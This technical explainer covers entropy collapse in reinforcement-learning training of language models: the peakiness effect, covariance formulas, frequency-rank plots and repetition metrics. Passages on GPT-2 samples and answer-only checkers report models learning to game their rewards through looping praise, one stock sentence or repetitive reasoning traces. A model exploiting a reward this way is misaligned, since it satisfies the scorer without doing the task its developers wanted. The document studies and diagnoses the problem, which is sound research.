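Random sampling can concentrate a distribution even if the reward carries no information. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They simulated the output layer of a translation model, with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting logits from a real trained model. They gave every token a reward of 1, so the expected update was exactly zero. After one REINFORCE step from each of 10,000 starting distributions, the average entropy had fallen from 2.9 to 2.85, a sharpening they call the peakiness effect.

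Sampled updates can take probability away from a token even when all tokens earn the same reward. In a two-token example, each token has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1, and the step size is 1. If the policy draws the first token, its logit rises by 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.5, so the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. Drawing the second token has the opposite effect. The two possible updates cancel on average, but each makes the distribution less even and lowers its entropy from 0.69 to 0.58 nats. The token that was drawn is then more likely to be drawn again.

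Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a related result for a model that writes paths through a graph, a network of connected points. A valid path earns 1 and an invalid one 0, with no baseline and no KL penalty. Once the model has stopped making invalid moves, everything it writes earns 1, just as in the constant-reward simulation. The theorem says that the expected KL divergence from an even spread over the valid moves to the policy never decreases from one step to the next. With $n$ valid moves and an even spread $U$, that divergence is

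$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k z_k - \ln n$$

The updates leave each logit unchanged on average, so the middle term also stays the same on average. The first term is convex (it curves upwards), so random changes to its inputs can only raise its average.

Their experiment used a one-layer transformer and a graph of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs of start and end points and stayed there. But the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A KL penalty kept the paths diverse but somewhat reduced training accuracy, because it also limits the probability of valid moves that the original model seldom made.

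The theorem depends on there being no baseline. Under GRPO, if all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the group causes no update, so a run would stop drifting on any prompt that the model always answers correctly. As long as some answers fail, however, the advantage is close to random noise for any token that didn't affect the outcome, such as one of two equally good opening words. This noise could favor one option by chance, which could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the answer that was initially less likely.

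This kind of noise can also raise entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) analyses training on random rewards and proves that, without PPO's limit on how far probabilities may move, the change in entropy depends on the starting distribution. Policies that already strongly favour a few tokens can gain entropy. If the two-token example starts from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, average entropy rises after one step, though by less than 0.001, because draws of the rare token are infrequent but move the probabilities a long way. The divergence that Wang and colleagues use still rises in this case, from 0.51 to 0.54, because it gives equal weight to the logarithm of each token's probability. This makes it more informative than entropy about the loss of rare tokens.

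### The dispute over machine translation

Choshen and colleagues also ran their simulation with an informative reward. The reward was 2 for one designated token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps. Collapse is optimal here, since the best policy always produces the token with reward 2. But on average over 100 runs, that token became the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. In many cases, the policy put almost all its probability on the wrong token.

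They then trained a real German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation overlaps with a human reference. The average entropy of the next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a constant reward of 1, BLEU reached 30.72. They suspected that much of the improvement came from sharpening and had little to do with the reward. Their suspicion grew when subtracting a constant baseline, which normally speeds up learning, stopped the system from improving.

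In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disagreed, pointing out that the earlier experiments had made little use of baselines or higher sampling temperatures, both of which help a model learn from less probable tokens. They also noted that a model gains little from more training on the kind of text it already knows, so they took a system trained on news and other general text and adapted it to a different collection. The table shows the BLEU score on the new collection and how much the average probability of the top token rose.

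| Training | Rise in top token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, reward from BLEU | 89% | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 95% | 24.53 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 115% | 20.35 |

The constant reward sharpened the model the most and brought no improvement. When a model was adapted to text of a familiar kind, the top token's probability rose by 17% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2, compared with 25% with ordinary sampling, while the BLEU scores were almost the same. Baselines and higher temperatures also helped move correct tokens up from the lowest ranks.

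This is good evidence that the reward matters and that improvement does not depend on sharpening. But every one of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reinforcement learning runs, including those with the best translations, raised the top token's probability, so their results are not evidence against the sharpening itself. The two papers also agree that gains are small when the model already knows the material.

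### Covariance and the fall in entropy

Research on reasoning models has taken up the same question in terms of entropy. The starting point is the effect of one logit on the entropy $H$ at a position, which is $-p_v(\ln p_v + H)$. Since $-H$ is the average of $\ln p$, the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. Adding up the effects of small changes in all the logits gives

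$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v p_v(\ln p_v + H)\,\Delta z_v = -\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\ln p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the logits of already probable tokens rise more than those of improbable ones, and entropy then falls. If training follows the gradient, $\Delta z_v$ equals $\eta\, p_v A_v$, with $A_v$ the advantage of token $v$, and the formula becomes

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\ln p_v,\ p_v A_v\big)$$

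*CE-GPPO* (2025) gives this derivation step by step. For the example with two correct tokens and one wrong one, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0095 at a step size of 1, but the actual fall is 0.037. The formula holds only for small steps, and at a step size of 0.01 it is accurate to about 3%.

The formula became prominent through Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In their runs the covariance was positive for most of training, which explains why entropy kept falling. Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families, with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the whole run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. One curve fitted the relation between the score $R$ and the entropy $H$:

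$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of tokens the model chooses between, the curve is a straight line in that number. Its ceiling is $b - a$, which the model reaches when only one effective choice remains. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the next 200 with an error of about 1%. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a curve of the same form, but only under restrictive assumptions, including a learning rate that shrinks exponentially.

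The curve describes only runs without entropy control, and results from the same group suggest that a model can improve without giving up as much entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the group's method in an open-source training library, reports that restricting updates on high-covariance tokens gave better scores than GRPO and kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where GRPO's plateaued. The predicted ceiling therefore applies to training without entropy control, and the model may be able to exceed it with a different method.

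Tests of the covariance formula have given very different results. Yu and colleagues compared successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from 11 runs. The formula gave the right sign for the change in entropy in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared consecutive training steps instead and found only weak correlations. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of just 0.08 between estimated and actual changes for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their own estimate, which calculates the change separately for each context, reached 0.72.

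Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each test puts into the formula. The version with $\Delta z_v$ follows from calculus and must hold for small changes. The version with advantages also assumes that each logit moves independently and that the optimiser takes plain gradient steps. *Revisiting Entropy* suggests that the optimiser may be responsible, since those used in practice transform the gradient before applying it. Hao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an assumption that entropy is the same across all the prompts in a batch. Single steps are also noisier than the longer stretches between checkpoints. The formula soundly explains the direction of change over many steps, but it is not reliable for forecasting the next step.

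### Four combinations of probability and advantage

Hao and colleagues sort the updates on individual tokens by whether the token was probable and whether the output containing it scored above or below average.

| | Output scored above average | Output scored below average |
|---|---|---|
| Common token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Suppose a model is trained to write tea descriptions, and "delightful" is a common word in them while "bergamot" is rare. Rewarding a description that contains "delightful" makes an already likely word more likely. Penalizing one that contains "bergamot" removes most of the little probability that word had, and the common words gain. Both updates lower entropy. Rewarding "bergamot" or penalizing "delightful" raises entropy by moving probability to less likely words. Entropy collapse means that the updates that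 lower entropy outweigh those that raise it over many steps.

The boundary between common and rare depends on the distribution. In *On the Entropy Dynamics*, which considers a change to one logit, it lies at a probability of $e^{-H}$. Luo and colleagues account for the change that a sampled update makes to every logit, and find

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -A\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p(\ln p + H) - \sum_u p_u^2(\ln p_u + H)$$

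where $p$ is the probability of the token that the policy drew. The function $\Phi$ is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, and its boundary lies somewhat above $e^{-H}$. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) arrives at the same decomposition. In the three-token example the two boundaries are 0.425 and about 0.47, so the wrong token, at 0.45, counts as common by one and rare by the other. The fuller calculation gives these effects per unit of step size:

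| Token drawn | Chance of drawing it | Effect on entropy if drawn | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.50 | −0.0155 | −0.0077 |
| Rare, correct | 0.05 | +0.0692 | +0.0035 |
| Wrong | 0.45 | −0.0116 | −0.0052 |

Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to the −0.0095 that the covariance formula gave. Drawing the rare correct token raises entropy about 4.5 times as much as drawing the common one lowers it, but the rare token is drawn only a tenth as often. Luo and colleagues identify this imbalance in sampling as the basic cause of entropy collapse under GRPO.

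They also prove that the effects cancel exactly, on average, when the advantage is independent of which token the policy drew. This agrees with the constant-reward simulation, where the expected update was zero and the loss of entropy came from the finite size of the steps. Under their assumptions about long outputs, the net effect in ordinary training is the small difference between much larger opposing effects, so giving somewhat more weight to rare tokens in good outputs can be enough to reverse it. Without such a change, the loss of entropy reinforces itself, because the policy makes fewer of the rare-token draws that would counteract a further fall.

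Xu and colleagues measured this imbalance while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During the first 50 steps, their estimates of the token-level effects added up to a strongly negative total, and entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25, soon reaching nearly zero. Much the same happened when they made only one update per batch. PPO's limit on probability changes never takes effect with a single update, so it cannot be the sole cause of the collapse. Their formula weights tokens differently from that of Hao and colleagues by an extra factor of $1-p$, which changes the size of each estimate but not its sign.

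Experiments suggest that updates on rewarded outputs cause entropy to collapse. Hao and colleagues trained one model only on outputs with positive advantages and another only on outputs with negative advantages. Entropy collapsed quickly in the first model and stayed high in the second. Most tokens in any sample are common, so rewarding whole outputs mainly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, while penalising whole outputs mainly lowers it.

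Penalties can cause rare tokens to lose their probability even when entropy is high. A token with a probability of 0.001 contributes only about 0.007 nats to the entropy at its position. If its probability falls to zero while the split between two common tokens moves from 60:40 to 55:45, entropy goes up.

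## Making and reading a token frequency-rank plot

A frequency-rank plot shows the loss of rare tokens, which may not be visible in the entropy. It plots each token's frequency in a large sample of text against its rank by frequency. Comparing the curves for the reference model and the trained policy on the same axes shows the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Making the plot

1. Give both models the same prompts, in the same proportions. Otherwise a gap between the curves may only mean that one model wrote about different things.

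2. Sample at temperature 1 and turn off truncation. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018), which studied an older type of neural network, found that frequency fell faster with rank at low temperatures. *Top-p* sampling also removes rare tokens. At $p = 0.9$, it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest at every step.

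3. Split both sets of text with the same tokeniser. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokeniser alone, so this matters mainly when comparing different model families. One tokeniser may treat "bergamot" as a single rare token while another builds it from three common fragments. In that case it is better to count whole words.

4. Count only generated tokens, and reduce the larger sample until both have the same total. Removing whole outputs at random is safer than cutting off their ends, since endings use different words from openings.

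5. Count each token, then sort each model's counts from largest to smallest.

6. Plot count against rank with logarithmic scales on both axes. On ordinary axes the tail is indistinguishable from zero.

Skipping step 4 can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the tea merchant compares 1,000 descriptions of 40 tokens each from before training with 1,000 descriptions of 90 tokens each from after it. Even if both models drew tokens from the same Zipf distribution, with an exponent of 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the first sample would contain about 10,900 different tokens and the second about 18,500. Training would seem to have increased the variety of tokens, although the difference would come only from the longer descriptions.

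On logarithmic axes, Zipf's law is a straight line, because $f(r) = C/r^s$ becomes

$$\log f(r) = \log C - s \log r$$

A larger exponent $s$ gives a steeper line and a thinner tail. Real curves bend, and at the far right finite sampling breaks them into steps, where hundreds or thousands of tokens share a count of one, two or three. A token that should appear once in 100,000 tokens is missing from about 37% of samples of that size, so its absence from one sample is weak evidence that the model has lost it. Splitting the reference model's outputs into two halves and plotting both shows how much curves differ through sampling noise alone. A gap between the reference and the trained policy is worth explaining only if it is clearly larger than the gap between the halves, with all samples cut to the same size.

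### Turning the curve into numbers

Three numbers summarise most of what matters for the tail: how many different tokens appear in a sample of fixed size, what share of all occurrences lies beyond a chosen rank, and how steep the curve is. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens that follow Zipf's law, the share beyond rank $k$ is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} r^{-s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{V} r^{-s}}$$

For $V = 50{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 34% ($1 - 7.49/11.40$) at an exponent of 1.0 and about 8% ($1 - 3.51/3.80$) at an exponent of 1.3.

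| | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share beyond rank 100 | 54% | 19% |
| Share beyond rank 1,000 | 34% | 8% |
| Share beyond rank 10,000 | 14% | 2% |
| Different tokens expected in a sample of 100,000 | 19,700 | 6,500 |

A change in the exponent that looks small on the plot can remove three quarters of the text that used to come from the tail.

The three numbers can disagree, and the disagreement helps show how the distribution changed. Suppose 80% of a policy's tokens come from repeating one fixed sentence, and the rest are distributed exactly like those of a reference model with an exponent of 1.0. The share beyond rank 1,000 falls to about 7%, and a sample of 100,000 tokens contains about 6,700 different ones. Both figures are close to those for an exponent of 1.3. But past the first few ranks, which the fixed sentence occupies, every count has shrunk by the same factor,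 so the curve has moved down without getting steeper. The slope of the tail alone would therefore not reveal the change.

The slope is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Fitting a straight line to the plot by least squares gives every rank equal influence, so the many tokens that occur only once or twice dominate the result. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, warn that such estimates are unreliable and use maximum likelihood instead. In a form suited to a limited number of ranks $R$, this means choosing the $s$ that maximises

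$$L(s) = -N \ln \sum_{r=1}^{R} r^{-s} \;-\; s \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_r \ln r$$

where $c_r$ is the count at rank $r$ and $N$ is the sum of those counts. They stop at rank 10,000, because the power law breaks down further out, and they note that the exponent varies with the size of the sample. Sample size matters for another reason too. At an exponent of 1.0, the token at rank 10,000 occurs ten times only if the sample has at least 1.1 million tokens.

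A single slope may not fit the whole curve, because curves from real data often consist of segments with different slopes (*Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, 2025). *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) uses Mandelbrot's extension of Zipf's law, $f(r) \propto 1/(r+q)^s$, in which $q$ flattens the top of the curve and $s$ controls how quickly frequency falls in the tail.

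Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, fitted separate slopes for common and rare words, dividing them at rank 2,000. They had the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite eight collections of human documents while preserving the meaning, and added a ninth collection of questions with both human and ChatGPT answers. The slope for rare words was steeper in the model-written text than in the human text in all nine collections, but the slope for common words was flatter in eight. In one collection of forum answers, the slope for common words fell from 1.06 in the human text to 0.95 in the model-written text, while the slope for rare words rose from 1.65 to 1.85. A single slope fitted to the whole curve would have partly averaged out these opposite changes.

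### Four ways of training GPT-2

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman made early use of these plots to diagnose reinforcement learning in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020, published at ICLR 2021). They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, to satisfy 17 constraints, one at a time. Nine required a particular word, from "US", which GPT-2 used in about 7 of every 1,000 texts, to "amusing", which it used in about 6 of every 100,000. Four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics. The last four required a classifier to label the text as, for example, very positive or clickbait. Outputs were 25 tokens long for the single-word constraints and 40 for the others.

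For each constraint they compared four methods:

- plain REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for meeting the constraint and 0 otherwise;
- REINFORCE with a probability-weighted reward, equal to the original GPT-2's probability for the text if it met the constraint and 0 otherwise;
- PPO with the same 0-or-1 reward and a KL penalty, following an earlier method by Ziegler and colleagues;
- their own method, which trains the model towards an explicitly stated target distribution.

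They sampled from each trained model and kept 4,000 texts per constraint that satisfied it, or 68,000 texts per method. Without this filter, a model could ignore its constraint, keep all of GPT-2's variety, and look successful because of its long tail. Their own method had the longest tail. Plain REINFORCE had very low diversity, the probability-weighted version lost variety in almost every experiment, and the KL-penalised version lost variety in 5 of the 17 experiments.

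The samples explain what had gone wrong, and the failures turn out to be quite different. These are the results when the constraint was very positive text, with counts out of 10,000 samples:

| Method | What the samples looked like | Repeated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | Looping praise, such as "High quality performance high quality performance product" | Each listed text occurred once |
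| Probability-weighted REINFORCE | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10,000 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | The same sentence, and another about local news coverage | 4,418 and 3,560 |
| Their own method | Ordinary sentences, such as praise for a book | Each listed text occurred once |

Counting exact duplicates would have missed the looping texts, because the loops differed slightly from one another, and reading samples one at a time would have missed the journalism sentence, which is fluent and positive. Both failures shorten the tail of a frequency-rank plot, but in different shapes. Looping text gives a few words very high counts, after which the curve drops steeply. If a model always wrote one sentence of eleven different tokens, the curve would be flat for eleven ranks and then stop. With two dominant sentences, the curve would probably have two flat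 stretches, followed by a thin tail from the remaining 2,000 or so samples. Khalifa and colleagues used the plots alongside Distinct-n, which measures repetition within a text, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much texts resemble each other.

The probability-weighted result matches the formulas' prediction that, without a KL penalty, the best policy always generates the qualifying text with the highest probability under GPT-2.

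The KL-penalised result is more revealing because it differs from what the formula predicts. All qualifying texts earned the same reward of 1, so the optimal policy would have kept their relative probabilities from GPT-2. One sentence about journalism is very unlikely to have made up 44% of everything very positive that GPT-2 could write, so most of the loss must have come from the training process, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment. Top-p sampling at 0.9, which Khalifa and colleagues used both in training and to compute their diversity scores, may have exaggerated the loss.

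Filtering the text also means that the plot doesn't show how often a model met its constraint. When the required word was "Wikileaks", the samples listed for the KL-penalised and probability-weighted models were varied and fluent, but none contained the word. Those models had kept their variety because they hadn't learned the task. A frequency-rank plot of filtered text therefore needs the success rate beside it.

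The 68,000-text plot can also hide collapse because it pools the texts from all 17 constraints. A method that produced only one sentence per constraint would still put 17 different sentences in the pool, and variety in twelve constraints can hide a collapse in the other five. The paper's appendix therefore plots each constraint separately. Someone training a general assistant has the same problem when pooling prompts, and can make a separate plot for each type of task.

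### A good fit to Zipf's law does not mean good text

Meister and Cotterell show why checking whether a trained model's curve still follows Zipf's law is not a good test of the model. They trained several language models on English Wikipedia, generated a million texts from each and compared the first 10,000 ranks with human text. The models included a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and a trigram model, which picks each word using only the two before it. They measured the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the two are identical and can be at most 1.

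| Source of text | Gap from a fitted Zipf curve | Gap from the human curve |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.148 | – |
| Transformer, ordinary sampling | 0.150 | 0.004 |
| LSTM, ordinary sampling | 0.147 | 0.016 |
| Trigram model, ordinary sampling | 0.151 | 0.005 |
| Trigram model, beam sampling | 0.119 | 0.251 |

The trigram model with beam sampling, a procedure that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, fitted Zipf's law best, but they judged its text the worst. One of the samples they print begins "in 2010, the town was $13,467".

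The procedure above addresses this problem by comparing the policy with a real reference curve instead of an idealised line. This comparison would have exposed the beam-sampled text at once. But with ordinary sampling, the trigram model's text, which was also nonsense, matched the human curve almost as closely as the transformer's did. A good match between two curves is evidence that the overall distribution of common and rare tokens has survived, but not that the tokens form sensible sentences.

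The exponent is even less informative. The transformer's exponent was 1.199 with both ordinary and beam sampling, although with beam sampling the gap from the human curve was more than six times as large and the texts were on average over 40 words shorter.

*Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even purely random text generation produces a power-law tail. It recommends treating Zipf-like curves as a baseline pattern that provides little evidence about linguistic competence.

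A longer tail after training isn't necessarily an improvement. Reinforcement learning can break a model so that it mixes languages, invents spellings or emits stray fragments, all of which add rare tokens to its output. In the extreme case, a model that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce about 43,200 different tokens in a sample of 100,000, more than twice as many as a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1.0. The best safeguard is to draw a few dozen tokens at random from beyond rank 1,000 and read the sentences they came from.

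### Topic and word order

Subject matter can affect the curve as much as the writer does. Across the nine collections that Huang, Chen and colleagues studied, the tail slope of the human text ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, while human and Llama 3 text within the same collection differed by at most 0.20. Differences in collection size may explain some of that range, but *Proper Interpretation of Heaps' and Zipf's Laws* (2023) found the same kind of effect with lists of equal length. Twenty titles of academic articles on one subject reused words, while titles from unrelated subjects reused almost none.

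Using the same prompts doesn't remove this problem entirely, because a reward can change what a model writes about. If the tea merchant's reward model gives higher scores to stories about relaxing evenings, descriptions will mention sofas and candles more and tannins less. The tail might stay the same length while the tokens in it change completely. Since each model's tokens are sorted separately, the two curves can coincide even if rank 800 is "malty" before training and "candlelit" afterwards.

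A second plot reveals such swaps by keeping the tokens in the reference model's order and showing the trained policy's count for each one. Tokens that have disappeared show up as drops below the reference curve. Ratios of counts are better for this comparison than differences. Meister and Cotterell compared word probabilities by taking the largest difference for any word, and found that using only the 1,000 most common words gave almost the same result, so a measure like that would hardly register the loss of the tail. Ratios for single rare tokens are noisy, however, so it helps to group tokens into bands of similar reference frequency and compare the totals.

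The plot also ignores token order, so shuffling the tokens within each text would leave the curve unchanged, even if the order mattered to the model. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in short sequences of specially created tokens instead of ordinary words. When they shuffled these tokens before an 8-billion-parameter model wrote its answer, its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, although every token count, and therefore the curve, stayed the same.

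A token frequency-rank plot can miss repeated phrases. A model that opens every description with the same stock sentence may use enough different words elsewhere for the token curve to look normal. Plotting strings of two, three or four tokens in the same way is more likely to reveal the repetition. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that the curves for single words looked very similar in human and model-generated text, but the slopes differed more for longer strings.

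### Plots of recent models

Frequency-rank plots of models before and after reinforcement learning are still scarce. Most recent plots compare text from finished models with human text. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that their results fit with the use of RLHF to align models with human values. RLHF may well contribute to the steeper tails, but a comparison between human text and a finished chat model cannot separate its effect from those of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning or the instruction to rewrite a document. Separating them would require the same plot from checkpoints before and after each stage.

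Ramji and colleagues tracked token frequencies through reinforcement learning in models that reasoned with 64 new, initially meaningless tokens instead of ordinary language. After a supervised warm-up, a few of the tokens were already much more common than the rest, and some were hardly used. The team then trained with GRPO and a KL penalty for a million episodes. One token became far more common than the others, while some that had been rare were used more often. By the end, the frequencies roughly followed a power law.

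They interpret the power law as a sign that the model had learned a reusable reasoning language. The drop in accuracy after shuffling is better evidence for this, because meaningless text can also follow a power law. The more useful result for studying mode collapse is that the most common token and some rare tokens all became more frequent. Reinforcement learning therefore need not shorten every part of the tail. But the vocabulary had only 64 tokens and no history of human use, so this result is weak evidence about what happens to tens of thousands of ordinary words.

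Other recent work on RLVR compares probabilities at individual positions in a text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at positions where training had clearly changed the next-token distribution and measured how likely the trained model's top choice had been before training. With the DAPO algorithm, only about 5% of these top choices had started with a probability below 0.01, and with the SimpleRL training recipe almost none had. Training seldom turned a rare token into the top choice. The result doesn't show how many rare tokens became even rarer, which a frequency-rank plot would show. Making the plot takes little work beyond generating the samples, so a team that saves its checkpoints can check this for its own model.

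## Measuring repetition within an output and sameness across outputs

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, some trained models repeated the same few words over and over, while others produced fluent texts that were copies of one another. Many measures detect only one of these failures.

### Why a reward can pay for loops

Suppose the tea merchant's scorer counts warm words. An ordinary eight-word description with one warm word scores 1, and "lovely tea lovely tea lovely tea lovely tea" scores 4. Because the scorer ignores fluency, each repetition adds to the reward without a penalty. A learned reward model doesn't literally count words, but the repetitive praise in Khalifa and colleagues' GPT-2 samples suggests that a sentiment classifier can have a similar weakness.

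RLVR can also reward repetition, because many checkers evaluate only the final answer. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reasoning model from Zyphra, notes that a checker may accept a correct answer at the end of a long repetitive trace. The repetitive text then receives the full reward along with the answer.

Repeating a sentence also makes a model more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this in a 750-million-parameter model trained only to predict Wikipedia text. They fed it 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikipedia, books and random strings of tokens), repeating each sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token. More than 90% of tokens were more probable when their sentence had appeared once before. The average probability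 kept rising with further repetitions until it reached a ceiling. It rose faster and further for sentences that had a high initial probability than for random strings. The likely cause is that when the last few words match an earlier passage, the model takes a shortcut and predicts whatever came next in that passage.

Larger and newer models behave similarly. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repeating a sentence ten times made it significantly more probable in every language model it tested, and that even one repeated token could start the effect.

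If a looping model begins another round with probability $q$ each time, the expected number of further rounds is $q/(1-q)$. This rises from 1 at $q = 0.5$ to 9 at $q = 0.9$ and 99 at $q = 0.99$. When a looping output earns an above-average reward, the update raises the probability of every token in it, which raises $q$ further.

The KL penalty does little to stop a loop that has already started, because the reference model also tends to copy earlier text. If the policy continues the loop with a probability of 0.99 per token and the reference model assigns the same token 0.90, each token adds only $\beta \ln(0.99/0.90)$, or about $0.1\beta$, to the penalty. Most of the penalty comes from the first few tokens of the loop, before the reference model also gives the repetition a high probability.

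### Loops that come from decoding

Models trained without reinforcement learning can also loop, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The model in *Learning to Break the Loop* wrote the same sentence about a lunar crater again and again, although only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text repeat the one before. Greedy decoding favours probable sentences, whose probability rises most when they are repeated. Ordinary sampling sometimes draws a different token, which breaks the loop.

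Loops that a base model produces only under greedy decoding are weak evidence about the effect of training. If loops appear in the policy's samples at temperature 1 but not in the reference model's, training is the likely cause.

Repetition during decoding has become a problem again with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) sampled open models 20 times per problem on a high-school maths contest, at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Looping became rarer as the temperature rose.

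This detector is deliberately strict. It flags a two-token loop after 68 tokens, but a repeating 100-token paragraph only after 1,930. It therefore suits long reasoning traces but would miss most loops in a tea description.

Pipis and colleagues trace much of the looping to imperfect imitation. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. They illustrate how this can happen with a simple model in which a teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to an earlier point with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the correct step from four plausible alternatives spreads the 0.7 over five options, giving each 0.14. Going back still has probability 0.3 and is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Raising the temperature breaks the loop but doesn't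 teach the student the correct step, and in their tests the students' responses remained longer than the teacher's.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) separates loops of numbers from loops of statements. Number loops were about equally common in all types of model, while statement loops were significantly more common in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since many reasoning models learned from another model's traces.

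### Six measures on three small sets

Each of the following sets has four descriptions of eight words, counting each word as one token.

| Set | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Looping | "lovely tea", "so warm", "rich cup" and "pure joy", each repeated four times to make one description |
| Duplicated | "a smoky black tea with notes of pine", in all four descriptions |
| Healthy | "a smoky black tea with notes of pine"; "this malty assam stands up well to milk"; "bergamot oil gives earl grey its citrus scent"; "steep green leaves briefly or they turn bitter" |

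Distinct-n divides the number of different n-token strings by the number of all n-token strings. A looping description contains seven two-token strings, of which only two differ ("lovely tea" and "tea lovely"), so its Distinct-2 is 2/7, or 0.29. A duplicated description scores 1 by itself, because it never repeats a pair of words. Joining all four descriptions before counting changes the result: the duplicated set then has 7 different pairs out of 28, or 0.25. (These counts leave out pairs that straddle two descriptions.)

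Self-BLEU compares each text with the others. BLEU, the overlap score from machine translation, takes the share $p_n$ of a text's n-token strings that also occur in the comparison texts. For texts of equal length it is

$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-BLEU averages this over all the texts in the set. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Suppose a second description differs from the first only in its last word, "malt" instead of "pine". The shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, which gives 0.84. Replacing "tea" with "oolong" in the middle breaks more of the longer strings, so the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5 and the score drops to 0.50. Both changes replace a single word.

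Entropy over distinct answers counts identical texts as one answer and applies the usual entropy formula to the answer frequencies. Four different texts give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and four copies of one text give 0. Taking the exponential gives the effective number of answers, which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. This number can't exceed the number of samples, so a result of 4 from four samples shows only that nothing repeated. Outputs that end in a short answer, such as a number, can be grouped by that answer instead of by their full text.

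A compression ratio measures how much a standard file compressor, such as gzip, can shrink the text. The compressor replaces a passage that has already occurred with an instruction to copy it. A toy compressor might use one instruction for each new word and one for each copied passage. It would store "lovely tea" repeated four times as two words and one copy, which reduces eight words to three instructions, a ratio of 2.7. The duplicated set takes eight words and one copy, for a ratio of 32/9, or 3.6. The healthy set doesn't shrink at all. On texts this short, a real compressor's fixed overhead would obscure the difference.

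The direction of the compression ratio varies between papers. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the original size by the compressed size, so a high value means repetition. In *SPA* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts through rewritten documents, a low value means repetition.

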